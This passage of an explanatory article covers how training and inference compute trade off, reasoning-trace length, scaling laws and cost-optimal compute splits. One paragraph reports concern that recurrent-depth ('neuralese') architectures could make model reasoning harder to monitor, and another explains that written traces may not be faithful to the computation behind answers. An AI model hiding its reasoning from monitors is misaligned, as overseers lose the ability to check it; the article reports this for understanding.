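# Training compute, inference compute and the length of reasoning in AI models

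## Training compute, inference compute and written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call this intermediate text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Training the model takes a very large amount of computing power once (training compute), and answering each query takes a much smaller amount (inference compute). In 2024 OpenAI published curves showing that the accuracy of its o1 model rose with both kinds of compute. Researchers have since asked whether both must grow together for performance to keep rising, or whether a developer can use less of one and more of the other. They have also asked whether a longer trace means better or more careful reasoning.

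The effects of training compute and inference compute are hard to separate because training teaches a model to write long traces, and writing them is the main way the model then uses inference compute. If a model improves over a training run while its answers grow longer, the gain could come from the training, the extra text, or a combination of the two.

Training has two main stages, pretraining and, later, reinforcement learning (RL). During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make it better at predicting the next token. In the form of RL that matters most for reasoning models, developers pick maths or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores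 them, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote 16 attempts per question, according to *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Its accuracy and the length of its responses rose together during training, and researchers still disagree about why. Raschka (2025) notes in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* that a training method that makes responses longer also raises the cost of every response, whether or not the developer intended to spend more on inference.

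### What an answer costs

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out the standard estimates. For a model with $N$ parameters, processing one token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training costs about three times as much per token, because after each prediction the procedure works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust every parameter, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. So:

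$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND \qquad C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2NT$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $T$ the number of tokens in the answer, trace included.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. A 1,000-token answer takes $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and a 30,000-token answer takes thirty times as many, $6 \times 10^{15}$. Total inference compute equals training compute after the model has generated $3D$ tokens, regardless of $N$. For this model, that is 30 billion short answers or 1 billion long ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put worldwide usage at billions of queries a day, so a popular model that always wrote 30,000 tokens could plausibly use more compute for inference than for training within days or weeks.

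The estimates omit attention, the operation that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Over a whole answer, the compute for attention grows with the square of the answer's length. If the made-up model has 80 layers and an attention width of 10,000, attention adds less than half a percent to the short answer's compute but about 12% to the long one's, which raises the ratio between them from 30 to about 33. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them the $N$ in $2N$ should count only those parameters. $6ND$ undercounts the compute for RL, because the model has to write each attempt (about $2N$ per token) before training on it (about $6N$ more). Longer traces therefore increase the compute for RL training too.

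### Why written steps can help at all

Written reasoning helps large language models because it lets them carry out more computation in sequence. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Work inside a layer can run in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can follow one another before the model produces a token, however hard the question is. Once the model has written a token, it reads it back in at the bottom of the stack and can use it as an intermediate result in another pass through the layers.

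Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can, with $T$ written steps, solve any problem that a logic circuit with $T$ gates can solve. In their construction, each written token records the output of one gate, and the transformer looks up these outputs when it computes later gates.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks. One task was to find the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle acts on the result of the last. Models that wrote out the running result after each shuffle solved the task, while accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. To test whether the written steps helped simply by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues added a control in which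 a model learned to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back in. The control failed to solve the shuffling task, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from reading the results back in. On adding numbers modulo 7, a task that can be split into parallel pieces, the control models did well up to a reasonable input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat the number of reasoning steps as a resource, like time or memory, and ask how it has to grow with the length $n$ of the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the model gains little. Li and colleagues' intuition for this is that a trace this short has few enough possible versions for a parallel machine to try them all at once. If the number of steps grows in proportion to $n$, a transformer can follow any process that moves between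 a fixed set of states as it reads, which includes the shuffling task. If the number may grow as any polynomial in $n$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Most of these comparisons rest on the unproved assumption that TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, is smaller than P. With realistic numerical precision, transformers that answer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. Nearly everyone expects TC⁰ to be smaller than P, but the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the question as open. One benefit of written steps has been proved without any such assumption. If every number inside the network has a fixed number of digits, a transformer without written steps cannot tell whether a long enough string of bits contains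 an odd number of ones, but with written steps it can.

While the results so far show what a trace makes possible, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that some tasks require a long one. They use an abstract model in which only a limited amount of information about the earlier text can reach each new token. Under that limit, three tasks need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that cancel a third, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. When they ran the tasks on GPT-5.2, its token use grew roughly linearly with input size, and its performance fell sharply when they set the reasoning budget too low.

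Some problems have a minimum trace length, and a model that stops short of it will fail on at least some inputs. The theorems don't cover traces longer than the minimum, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that the commercial models often wrote far more than that. They also show that the minimum need not grow with the size of the question. For a task in which one entry points to the next, it depends on how many pointers the model has to follow. All of the proofs concern what a transformer with ideal parameters could do, not whether training finds those parameters.

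A model can also do extra serial work without writing text. A "looped" transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, sends the same token through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can match what deterministic written steps achieve in the same number of rounds. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a September 2026 report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Much of the discussion since has been about recurrent depth. For a looped model, the length of the trace would understate the serial work behind an answer, and $2N$ per token would understate the compute if $N$ counts the looped layers only once.

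### One long trace or many attempts

A developer can use thirty thousand tokens on a question in sequence, as one long trace, or in parallel, as thirty separate attempts of a thousand tokens each. Both take about the same amount of computation, though the separate attempts take slightly less because attention covers less text. At 100 tokens per second, the long trace takes five minutes, while the thirty attempts take ten seconds if run side by side. Brown judges parallel methods less efficient per unit of compute but expects waiting time to become the bottleneck for long traces.

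Parallel attempts raise the problem of which one to use. The most generous way to score them is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model that is right 10% of the time on some question reaches about 96% with thirty attempts. This only helps a user who can recognise the correct attempt, for instance by running a program against its tests. Without such a check the usual method is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Suppose the same model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. More votes then make the wrong answer more certain to win. That is why voting levels off while pass@k keeps climbing. In Brown's example, voting took Minerva, an early maths model from Google, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a test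 called MATH, and the gain flattened out before 100 attempts.

Users of commercial models mostly control inference compute through an effort setting. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* lists levels from "none" to "xhigh", and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five for that model, from "low" to "max". At any given level, the models still write less on simple tasks and more on hard ones, and at low effort Claude models may skip the reasoning trace altogether, as Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* page explains. A token budget is stricter. An OpenAI model stops when it reaches the user's token limit, sometimes before it has written any of the visible answer, and the user still pays.

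### The trace a user sees

The text under a heading such as "thinking" in a commercial product is usually a summary of the trace, not the trace itself. OpenAI does not release its models' raw reasoning tokens but offers an optional summary. Anthropic's guide *Thinking* says that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the raw text, and that the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return a summary only if the user asks for one. Google also offers "thought summaries" and applies its token budgets to the raw text they summarize.

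Companies still charge for the hidden reasoning tokens, so billing records are a better guide to the length of a trace than the displayed text. OpenAI's example usage record lists 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens, and the company gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Outsiders can therefore count the tokens in a commercial model's trace but not read them. Studies of what traces contain have to use models that expose the raw text, which are mostly models with public weights, and their findings may not apply to other models.

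### Right answers, valid steps, faithful traces and long traces

"Better reasoning" can mean several things, such as more correct answers or more correct steps, and a trace can improve in one way without the others. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, through an invalid step. Models can sometimes do this too, and a benchmark that marks only final answers cannot detect it. Li and colleagues counted a step-writing transformer as successful only if it predicted every step correctly, and they noted that this slightly understates its accuracy because it excludes right answers reached through wrong chains. They also cite earlier experiments in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning in the prompt still improved a model's answers.

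The steps a model writes can be valid without being the steps that produced its answer. For example, a model might have seen 16/64 = 1/4 many times in pretraining and recall the answer from memory, but still write out a correct division of the numerator and denominator by 16 first. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects the computation behind the answer. They can't determine this by reading the trace alone, so they have to run an experiment, such as altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, or examine the network's internal computation.

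Length is the easiest of the four to measure, but it doesn't guarantee any of the others. A model could simplify 16/64 correctly and then check the result ten more times, or it could cross out the sixes and defend that invalid method for a page. When a study reports that longer traces go with better reasoning, "better" nearly always refers to the final answer, because an automatic checker can score it. Calling the reasoning "more careful" is a claim about its steps and, if the care is supposed to have helped, about its faithfulness too.

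## Formal models of how training and inference compute combine

Researchers who say that training compute and inference compute must advance together can mean at least four different things. Let $T$ now stand for training compute, $I$ for the inference compute spent on each query, and $P$ for the performance the two produce. The four claims are:

- Neither input can replace the other. Performance depends on whichever input is scarcer, as the number of complete bicycles depends on frames and pairs of wheels. In symbols, $P = \min(T, cI)$ for some constant $c$.
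- Each input raises the returns to the other. Extra inference compute helps a well-trained model more than a poorly trained one, so $\partial^2 P / \partial T\,\partial I > 0$. Economists call such inputs complements.
- Training sets the inference ceiling. As $I$ grows, a given model's performance approaches a limit, and only more training raises that limit.
- The cheapest plan spends more on both. A developer who wants better performance at the lowest cost increases $T$ and $I$ together, even if increasing either one alone would also work.

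One of these claims can be true when the others are false. Suppose $P = T^a I^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, the usual starting point in economics. Under this function, a developer can always make up for less inference with more training, so the bicycle claim is false. $P$ also has no ceiling, because it keeps rising with $I$. Yet the cheapest way to raise $P$ is to spend more on both inputs. How much more to spend on each depends on the exchange rate between them, which several researchers have tried to measure.

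### Measured exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used the board game Hex, where training and inference compute are both easy to vary. Jones trained many versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations when it plays. The program runs its neural network once for each position in the tree, so inference compute is roughly proportional to the size of the search. An agent with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Training could replace search only until the search was down to one position, the smallest possible. Each trained agent's performance also levelled off as its search grew.

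In the Epoch AI report *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the exchange rate between training and search changes with playing strength. Among weak players, ten times the training could replace about forty times the search. Among strong players, it took about forty times the training to replace thirteen times the search, and at perfect play the trade-off vanished. Close to perfect play, a larger model was not enough to improve further without more search. A fixed amount of either training or search can therefore limit what the other achieves.

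The same report estimated how far other techniques can move compute between training and inference without changing performance. It counted only the range where the exchange rate was better than 6 to 1 in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× |
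| Tree search in Hex | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (deleting the least important parameters) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The last row is the least certain. It comes mainly from AlphaCode, a programming model whose pass@k showed no sign of levelling off over six orders of magnitude of inference compute. But pass@k for the maths model Minerva did level off, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that AlphaCode's would too with enough samples. They fitted their AlphaCode curve to data covering about half the range over which they used it. For most tasks, they expected the tradable range to stay constant or shrink as models improved.

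They cautiously estimated that, in most language-model tasks, using 10 to 100 times the inference compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. In tasks that involved some sequential reasoning, 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute could replace about a hundredfold increase. They did not fit a curve for chain of thought, because the available data mostly compared models with and without it, with little on different lengths. The figures predate reasoning models and leave out the technique those models rely on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still had to use them three years later in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and listed their age as a weakness.

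*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, builds both the exchange rate and its limited range into one formula:

$$\text{capability} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}, \qquad \iota \le \iota_{\max}$$

Here $C_T$ is training compute, $\iota$ is the factor by which a developer extends inference, and $m$ is between 1 and 2. If $m$ is 2 and the maximum extension is a hundredfold, extra inference can make a model perform as if it had received ten times its training compute. Inference substitutes for training at a steady rate up to that maximum, beyond which only more training helps. Someone who studied only one of these ranges could reasonably conclude either that inference can replace training or that training limits performance, depending on the range.

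### The cheapest split

Now suppose a developer expects $q$ queries and wants to reach some fixed value of $T^a I^b$ at the lowest total cost, $T + qI$. Raising training compute by 1% costs $0.01\,T$. It lets the developer cut inference per query by about $a/b$ percent without losing performance, which saves $0.01\,(a/b)\,qI$. If the saving is larger than the cost, the developer should shift more compute into training, and if it is smaller, out of training. At the cheapest plan the two are equal, so

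$$\frac{T}{qI} = \frac{a}{b}$$

Spending on training and inference splits in the ratio of their exponents, regardless of the target or the number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues derive the more general result that when a firm minimises cost under constant returns to scale, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%.

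The exchange rate determines the ratio of the exponents $a$ and $b$. At the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for sequential reasoning, 100 times the training compute has the same effect as 1,000 times the inference compute, so $100^a = 1000^b$. This gives $2a = 3b$, which means the developer should spend 60% on training and 40% on inference.

Take the hypothetical model from the previous section, which cost $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and give it a billion queries to answer. The rule allots $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to inference, or $4 \times 10^{15}$ per query, enough for about 20,000 tokens. Suppose the developer now wants the improvement that ten times as much of both inputs would bring. There are three ways to get it:

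- Multiply both by ten, for a total of $1 \times 10^{26}$ operations.
- Leave inference alone and multiply training by 46, for a total of about $2.8 \times 10^{26}$.
- Leave training alone and multiply inference by 316, for a total of about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$.

Expanding training compute or inference compute alone works, as does expanding both, so the two inputs are substitutes. The cheapest plan increases both by the same factor. Relying on training alone costs nearly three times as much, and relying on inference alone costs nearly thirteen times as much.

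This doesn't depend much on the Cobb-Douglas form. The cheapest plan would still increase training and inference in proportion if they were considerably easier or harder to substitute for each other, as long as the rate of substitution depends only on their ratio and the developer uses some of each. So when developers' spending on training and inference rises together, that is weak evidence that the two are complements, because partial substitutes would produce the same pattern.

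More queries can also raise the optimal training compute while lowering the optimal inference compute per query. With the 60:40 exponents and a fixed performance target, ten times as many queries makes the best training run about 2.5 times larger and cuts the best inference per query to about a quarter. Total inference compute still rises 2.5-fold, so training and inference grow together in total even though training replaces some of the inference behind each answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point qualitatively: billions of expected queries favour a better base model, while a few very valuable ones can justify heavy inference on each. In practice, the number of queries $q$ isn't fixed. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a better model increases demand for its tokens, so a larger training run creates some of the queries that pay for it.

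### Why spending might be roughly equal

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies this rule to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training used about three times as much compute per token as inference. Annual inference and training compute were therefore about equal, which the post argues is not a coincidence.

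Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that multiplying training compute by any factor allows it to divide inference compute by the same factor without changing performance. It could then use 10 units for each, reducing its total compute from 101 units to 20. Any very lopsided split can be improved in the same way. If a change of $\beta$ orders of magnitude in training compute is worth $\alpha$ orders of magnitude in inference compute, total compute is lowest when training's share is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

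That share changes slowly with the exchange rate. Jones's exchange rate for Hex implies 54% for training. The average rates in the table above imply shares from 37%, for training smaller models on more text, to 67%, for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check. *GATE*'s range for $m$ gives 50% to 67%, and Toby Ord's estimate for RL, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses, would give about a third. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if a tenfold change in one input were worth a ten-billion-fold change in the other, which is far from any of these estimates.

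The rule is weakest when a developer has little room to trade between training and inference compute, because it uses the exchange rate at the developer's current position and needs trades to be possible in both directions. If a company has already used every known way of saving inference and still spends most of its compute on inference, it can't reach an even split by trading more training for less inference. The post describes this as the most likely way for its conclusion to fail. It also doesn't account for compute bought later tending to be cheaper, or for developers having to choose a training run before they know how much people will use the model.

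It is also unclear what to count as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a company also pays for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A company might therefore have a very different budget if it matched its inference spending to all of its research rather than to its final runs alone. The rule covers only spending that can reduce inference. Experiments presumably do so at some rate, but nobody has measured it.

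Even the final run combines pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law in which the best share of compute for RL rises with total compute, so a single exponent for "training" may not stay constant as budgets grow. Given these caveats, the argument supports equality only to within about an order of magnitude.

### The Train-to-Test laws

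The models so far treat training compute as a single quantity. In practice a developer also has to choose how large a model to train, and that choice affects the price of every answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include it. They start from the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. (The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct output, so lower is better.) They then add a term for the number of attempts $k$ at each question:

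$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + \frac{G}{k^\gamma}$$

$E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to data. With several attempts, $L$ is the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$. The developer minimises it under two separate budgets:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

Model size affects both training and inference compute. A smaller model can be trained on more text with the same training budget and make more attempts with the same inference budget, though each attempt is more likely to fail. The Chinchilla rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, does not account for inference compute. Under the Train-to-Test laws, the best models are much smaller and trained on far more text, which is called overtraining.

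Roberts and colleagues tested this on 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, using eight simple tasks. One of them, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. At equal budgets, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9%, while the best model trained by the Chinchilla rule, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3%. The smaller model did better because it had trained on about 115 billion tokens and got 27 attempts at each passage, compared with about 9 billion tokens and two attempts for the larger one.

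The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, although some scores were tiny (0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions). They also scored higher after fine-tuning on the three tasks that came with training data. On SciQ, another science test, one kind of fine-tuning raised the overtrained models' score from 1.2% to 66.8% and the other models' score from 0.22% to 57.6%, so the gap grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio. Fine-tuning made the recommended overtraining somewhat less extreme, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

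Roberts and colleagues tested the law's predictions by fitting it to 85 models and forecasting the performance of the other 21, all heavily overtrained. The average error was 2.8%, and the models performed slightly worse than forecast. This is good evidence for the law at this scale, but their largest forecasts are for training budgets about 400,000 times bigger than any they used.

Under the formula, the best model size moves back up towards the Chinchilla value when the inference budget is big enough. Small models can make the most attempts, but the $k$ term has diminishing returns, and a big enough budget lets even a large model make plenty of attempts. Roberts and colleagues found that the recommended degree of overtraining was fairly stable across the inference budgets they tried.

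Under this law, once the developer has chosen the best model size, a 1% increase in the training budget lowers the loss in proportion to $\beta B/D^\beta$, and a 1% increase in the inference budget lowers it in proportion to $\gamma G/k^\gamma$. By the same argument as before, the cheapest plan splits total spending between training and inference in the ratio of these two quantities. They shrink at different rates as budgets grow, so the best split changes with scale. A developer who already uses many attempts per question should put more of the next increase into training.

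#### Whether the law contains a ceiling

In the formula above, training limits how much inference compute can lower the loss. As $k$ grows, the last term approaches zero and the loss approaches $E + A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$, which only a larger or longer-trained model can reduce. But Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second version, which models accuracy directly and has no such limit.

The second version accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose a model solves each question in half of a test 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%. Putting that average into the pass@k formula gives 96% after thirty attempts, but the true figure is 50%. The second version therefore assumes that success rates across questions follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on $N$ and $D$. Under this distribution,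 no question has a success rate of exactly zero, so predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as $k$ grows, however poor the model.

The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about unlimited inference, though both support overtraining within the budgets tested. The second had a larger forecasting error, 8.4%, but that comparison covers moderate numbers of attempts and doesn't show what happens far beyond that range. Each version's prediction about a ceiling follows from the shape of the curve that Roberts and colleagues chose. Finding out which is right requires experiments that increase inference until performance stops improving.

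#### Attempts and traces

These laws describe repeated sampling. The inference budget $2Nk$ counts each attempt as a single token, and the models answered with a word or a short phrase. The laws have no variable for the length of a reasoning trace. Separate attempts can't build on one another as the steps of a trace do, so a law for one kind of inference may not apply to the other.

Pass@k is also useful only where someone can recognise a correct attempt. On LAMBADA, the small model's 27 guesses included the missing word 49.9% of the time, but a user who didn't already know the word would have no reliable way to pick it out. Zhao adds that the simple formula treats attempts as independent, but that real attempts often share the same mistake, so extra ones can add little.

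Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), the transcript of a talk by Roberts, describes a further gap. A listener suggested that heavier post-training might make a model's attempts more alike, raising the success rate when it gets a few attempts but lowering it when it gets many. Roberts replied that the experiments had used the same fine-tuning method for every model and that the law does not model how to divide compute between post-training and inference. This is a serious omission for reasoning models, which learn to use long traces during RL. The Train-to-Test results are convincing on a narrower point, that a developer who plans to sample a model many times and can check its answers should train a smaller model for longer.

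### How the scale changes the answer

Unlike the other three claims, the claim that each input raises the returns to the other can be true or false depending on the units used to measure performance.

In the Train-to-Test formula, the terms for training and for attempts simply add up. Going from 10 attempts to 100 lowers $L$ by the same amount for every model, good or bad, so on this scale the inputs don't interact. But $L$ is minus the logarithm of a probability, and undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

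$$e^{-L} = e^{-E} \cdot e^{-A/N^\alpha} \cdot e^{-B/D^\beta} \cdot e^{-G/k^\gamma}$$

Because $L$ is an average of logarithms, $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the success probabilities, which is never higher than the ordinary average. Suppose a model starts with a success probability of 10%, and better training and extra attempts each lower the loss by 0.69, enough to double that probability. Either one alone raises it to 20%, and both together raise it to 40%. Better training therefore adds 10 percentage points without the extra attempts and 20 points with them. The two inputs are complements when performance is measured as probability, but under the same law and with the same data, they don't interact when it is measured as log-loss.

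The Hex results have the same property. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted playing strength, measured in Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), as the sum of a training term and a search term. On that scale, the same amount of search adds the same number of points to every agent's rating. But adding 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so the two terms multiply when strength is measured in odds, and more training increases the gain from search and vice versa.

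The interaction can even change sign. Suppose better training raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 20%. From the pass@k formula:

| Attempts | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 24 |
| 30 | 96% | 99.9% | 4 |

Going from one attempt to ten increases how much better training adds to the success rate. Going from ten to thirty reduces it, because hardly any failures remain to remove. Zhao describes a similar pattern, in which inference helps models of middling skill most, since weak models mostly repeat their failures and strong ones have little left to gain. Measured by failure rate instead, better training has a larger proportional effect at thirty attempts (the last row), where it cuts failures from 4.2% to 0.12%, a factor of 34, than at a single attempt, where it cuts them only from 90% to 80%. On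 a logarithmic scale of failures, training and extra attempts are complements throughout.

Each of these scales is valid. A company that earns money for each solved problem has reason to care about percentage points, and one that needs very high reliability has reason to care about the failure rate. A finding that inference compute helps better-trained models more is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified. Test scores that bunch near 0% or 100% can also, by themselves, create or hide an interaction between training and inference compute.

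The other three claims depend only on which combinations of training and inference perform equally well. If a small model with a thousand attempts matches a large model with ten, it does so whether performance is measured in accuracy, log-loss or Elo. Similarly, if no amount of inference brings a weakly trained model up to the level of a strongly trained one, changing the units won't close the gap. An experiment can test for such a gap directly by giving the weaker model more and more inference and checking whether it catches up.

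## Experiments on whether better training makes longer reasoning pay

In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 Latent Space interview, Noam Brown argued that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra reasoning can help it. If researchers had applied reasoning methods to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, "I don't think it would have gotten you almost anything", he said. He compared this to a pigeon, which would play chess no better after thinking for a thousand years. As informal evidence, he said that people had prompted very small models to write out their steps and seen little benefit, while bigger models did improve. He added that he hadn't made the measurements needed to define the effect clearly.

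The pigeon is an extreme case of a low inference ceiling. Another example from the same interview is GPT-4.5, a large model that answers without a reasoning trace. It played decent tic-tac-toe but sometimes made mistakes. Brown thought it would need reasoning to play perfectly, but that a later model might play perfectly without it, in which case training would replace reasoning. The interview also gives the example of a person's date of birth, which a model without web access either knows or doesn't, so reasoning gets it little further than an educated guess. Whether better training makes reasoning more or less useful probably depends on the task and on how good the model already is.

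*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model with extra inference compute could match one 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. This sounds like the opposite of Brown's claim, but on the hardest problems extra inference did little, and a larger model was the better use of compute. Repeated sampling shows why the small model's initial success rate matters. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while one that solves it one time in a million has a 0.01% chance.

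The most direct way to test Brown's claim is to train the same model to several degrees, let each version reason at several lengths, and compare how their performance changes with length. This is expensive for large models, so researchers have mostly used small models or varied only part of the training.

### What pretraining adds to reinforcement learning

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* based its joint law on experiments with chess, which kept costs down. The researchers pretrained transformers of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only moves, each written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. Fine-tuning then taught them to write a reasoning trace before choosing a move. The trace listed several ways the game might continue, one after another. Finally, the researchers trained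 the models with RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They ran this stage on 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

Better pretraining helped in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after a given amount of RL, and this relationship grew tighter as RL continued (the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99). Models that had trained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The law combines the two effects:

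$$\text{accuracy} = f(\text{pretraining loss}) + g(N, D)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $g$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. This gain depends more on the number of pretraining tokens $D$ than on the number of parameters $N$.

When compute was scarce, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL did little for a weak model. As the compute budget grew, further pretraining helped less and less, and RL became a better use of additional compute. In the best allocations for the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased.

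The finding that RL gains steepen with pretraining is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The researchers expected accuracy to follow an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows, but most of their runs were too short to show the whole curve, so they fitted a straight line to the part they had. An S-curve is flat at both ends, so a poorly pretrained model could have a shallow slope just because it is still near the bottom, even if it would later climb as steeply as the others. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models' measured slopes did fall because those models were already near the top. For this reason, the researchers describe the relationship as a local trend. Only the 20-million-parameter runs covered enough of the curve to estimate a ceiling, and in those runs a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling.

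That ceiling is on what RL can achieve, though, not inference, and RL and pretraining are both training compute. Every model had the same limit of 3,072 tokens per response, and the researchers didn't measure how accuracy changed as a finished model wrote more or less. The conclusion that pretraining makes longer reasoning more useful therefore depends on assuming that RL works mainly by teaching models to use their traces better. This was partly true of the chess models. After RL, their traces contained better candidate moves, and they more often chose the best move they had considered. But they considered more alternatives rather than looking further ahead, and they still struggled to find lines of more than five moves.

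The study did vary inference compute in one way, by changing the number of attempts. RL raised pass@1 at every model size. It also raised pass@16 in the smallest of the four models, but in the larger ones pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. If RL raises pass@1 from 20% to 40% while pass@16 stays at 60%, for example, the fifteen extra attempts add 20 percentage points instead of 40. In this case, RL partly substitutes for repeated sampling. More pretraining did raise pass@16, often by more than the same compute spent on RL.

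The researchers looked at individual positions to see why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started below 5% probability, but it also made the model more committed to wrong moves. When the model gets sixteen attempts, this stronger commitment to wrong moves can cancel the benefit of promoting correct ones.

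A side comparison in the study comes closer to Brown's claim. Before RL, the researchers compared models that had learned to move immediately with models that had learned to write a trace first. Moving immediately gave a better pass@1, but in the 200- and 680-million-parameter models, writing a trace gave the best pass@16. The study doesn't report this advantage for the two smaller sizes. Only the more capable models seem to benefit from written reasoning, though part of the difference between sizes may be an artefact. The researchers had meant to adjust the models' position encoding for texts longer than those in pretraining, but the adjustment was missing from these runs, and adding it helped the small models most.

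To check whether the main pattern extends beyond chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions, the first after 10 billion tokens and the last after 200 billion. They gave each version the same fine-tuning and then RL on about 25,000 maths problems. Later versions reached higher accuracy and improved faster during RL. This gives the chess results some support, but it comes from one pretraining run at one model size. It also shares a limitation with the chess experiments, because the extra compute went into RL rather than longer answers.

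### Reasoning past the trained length

A developer who trains a model with RL has to set a token limit for each attempt, because an attempt that never ends can't be scored. A model that has learned to reason within 16,000 tokens may not make good use of 32,000.

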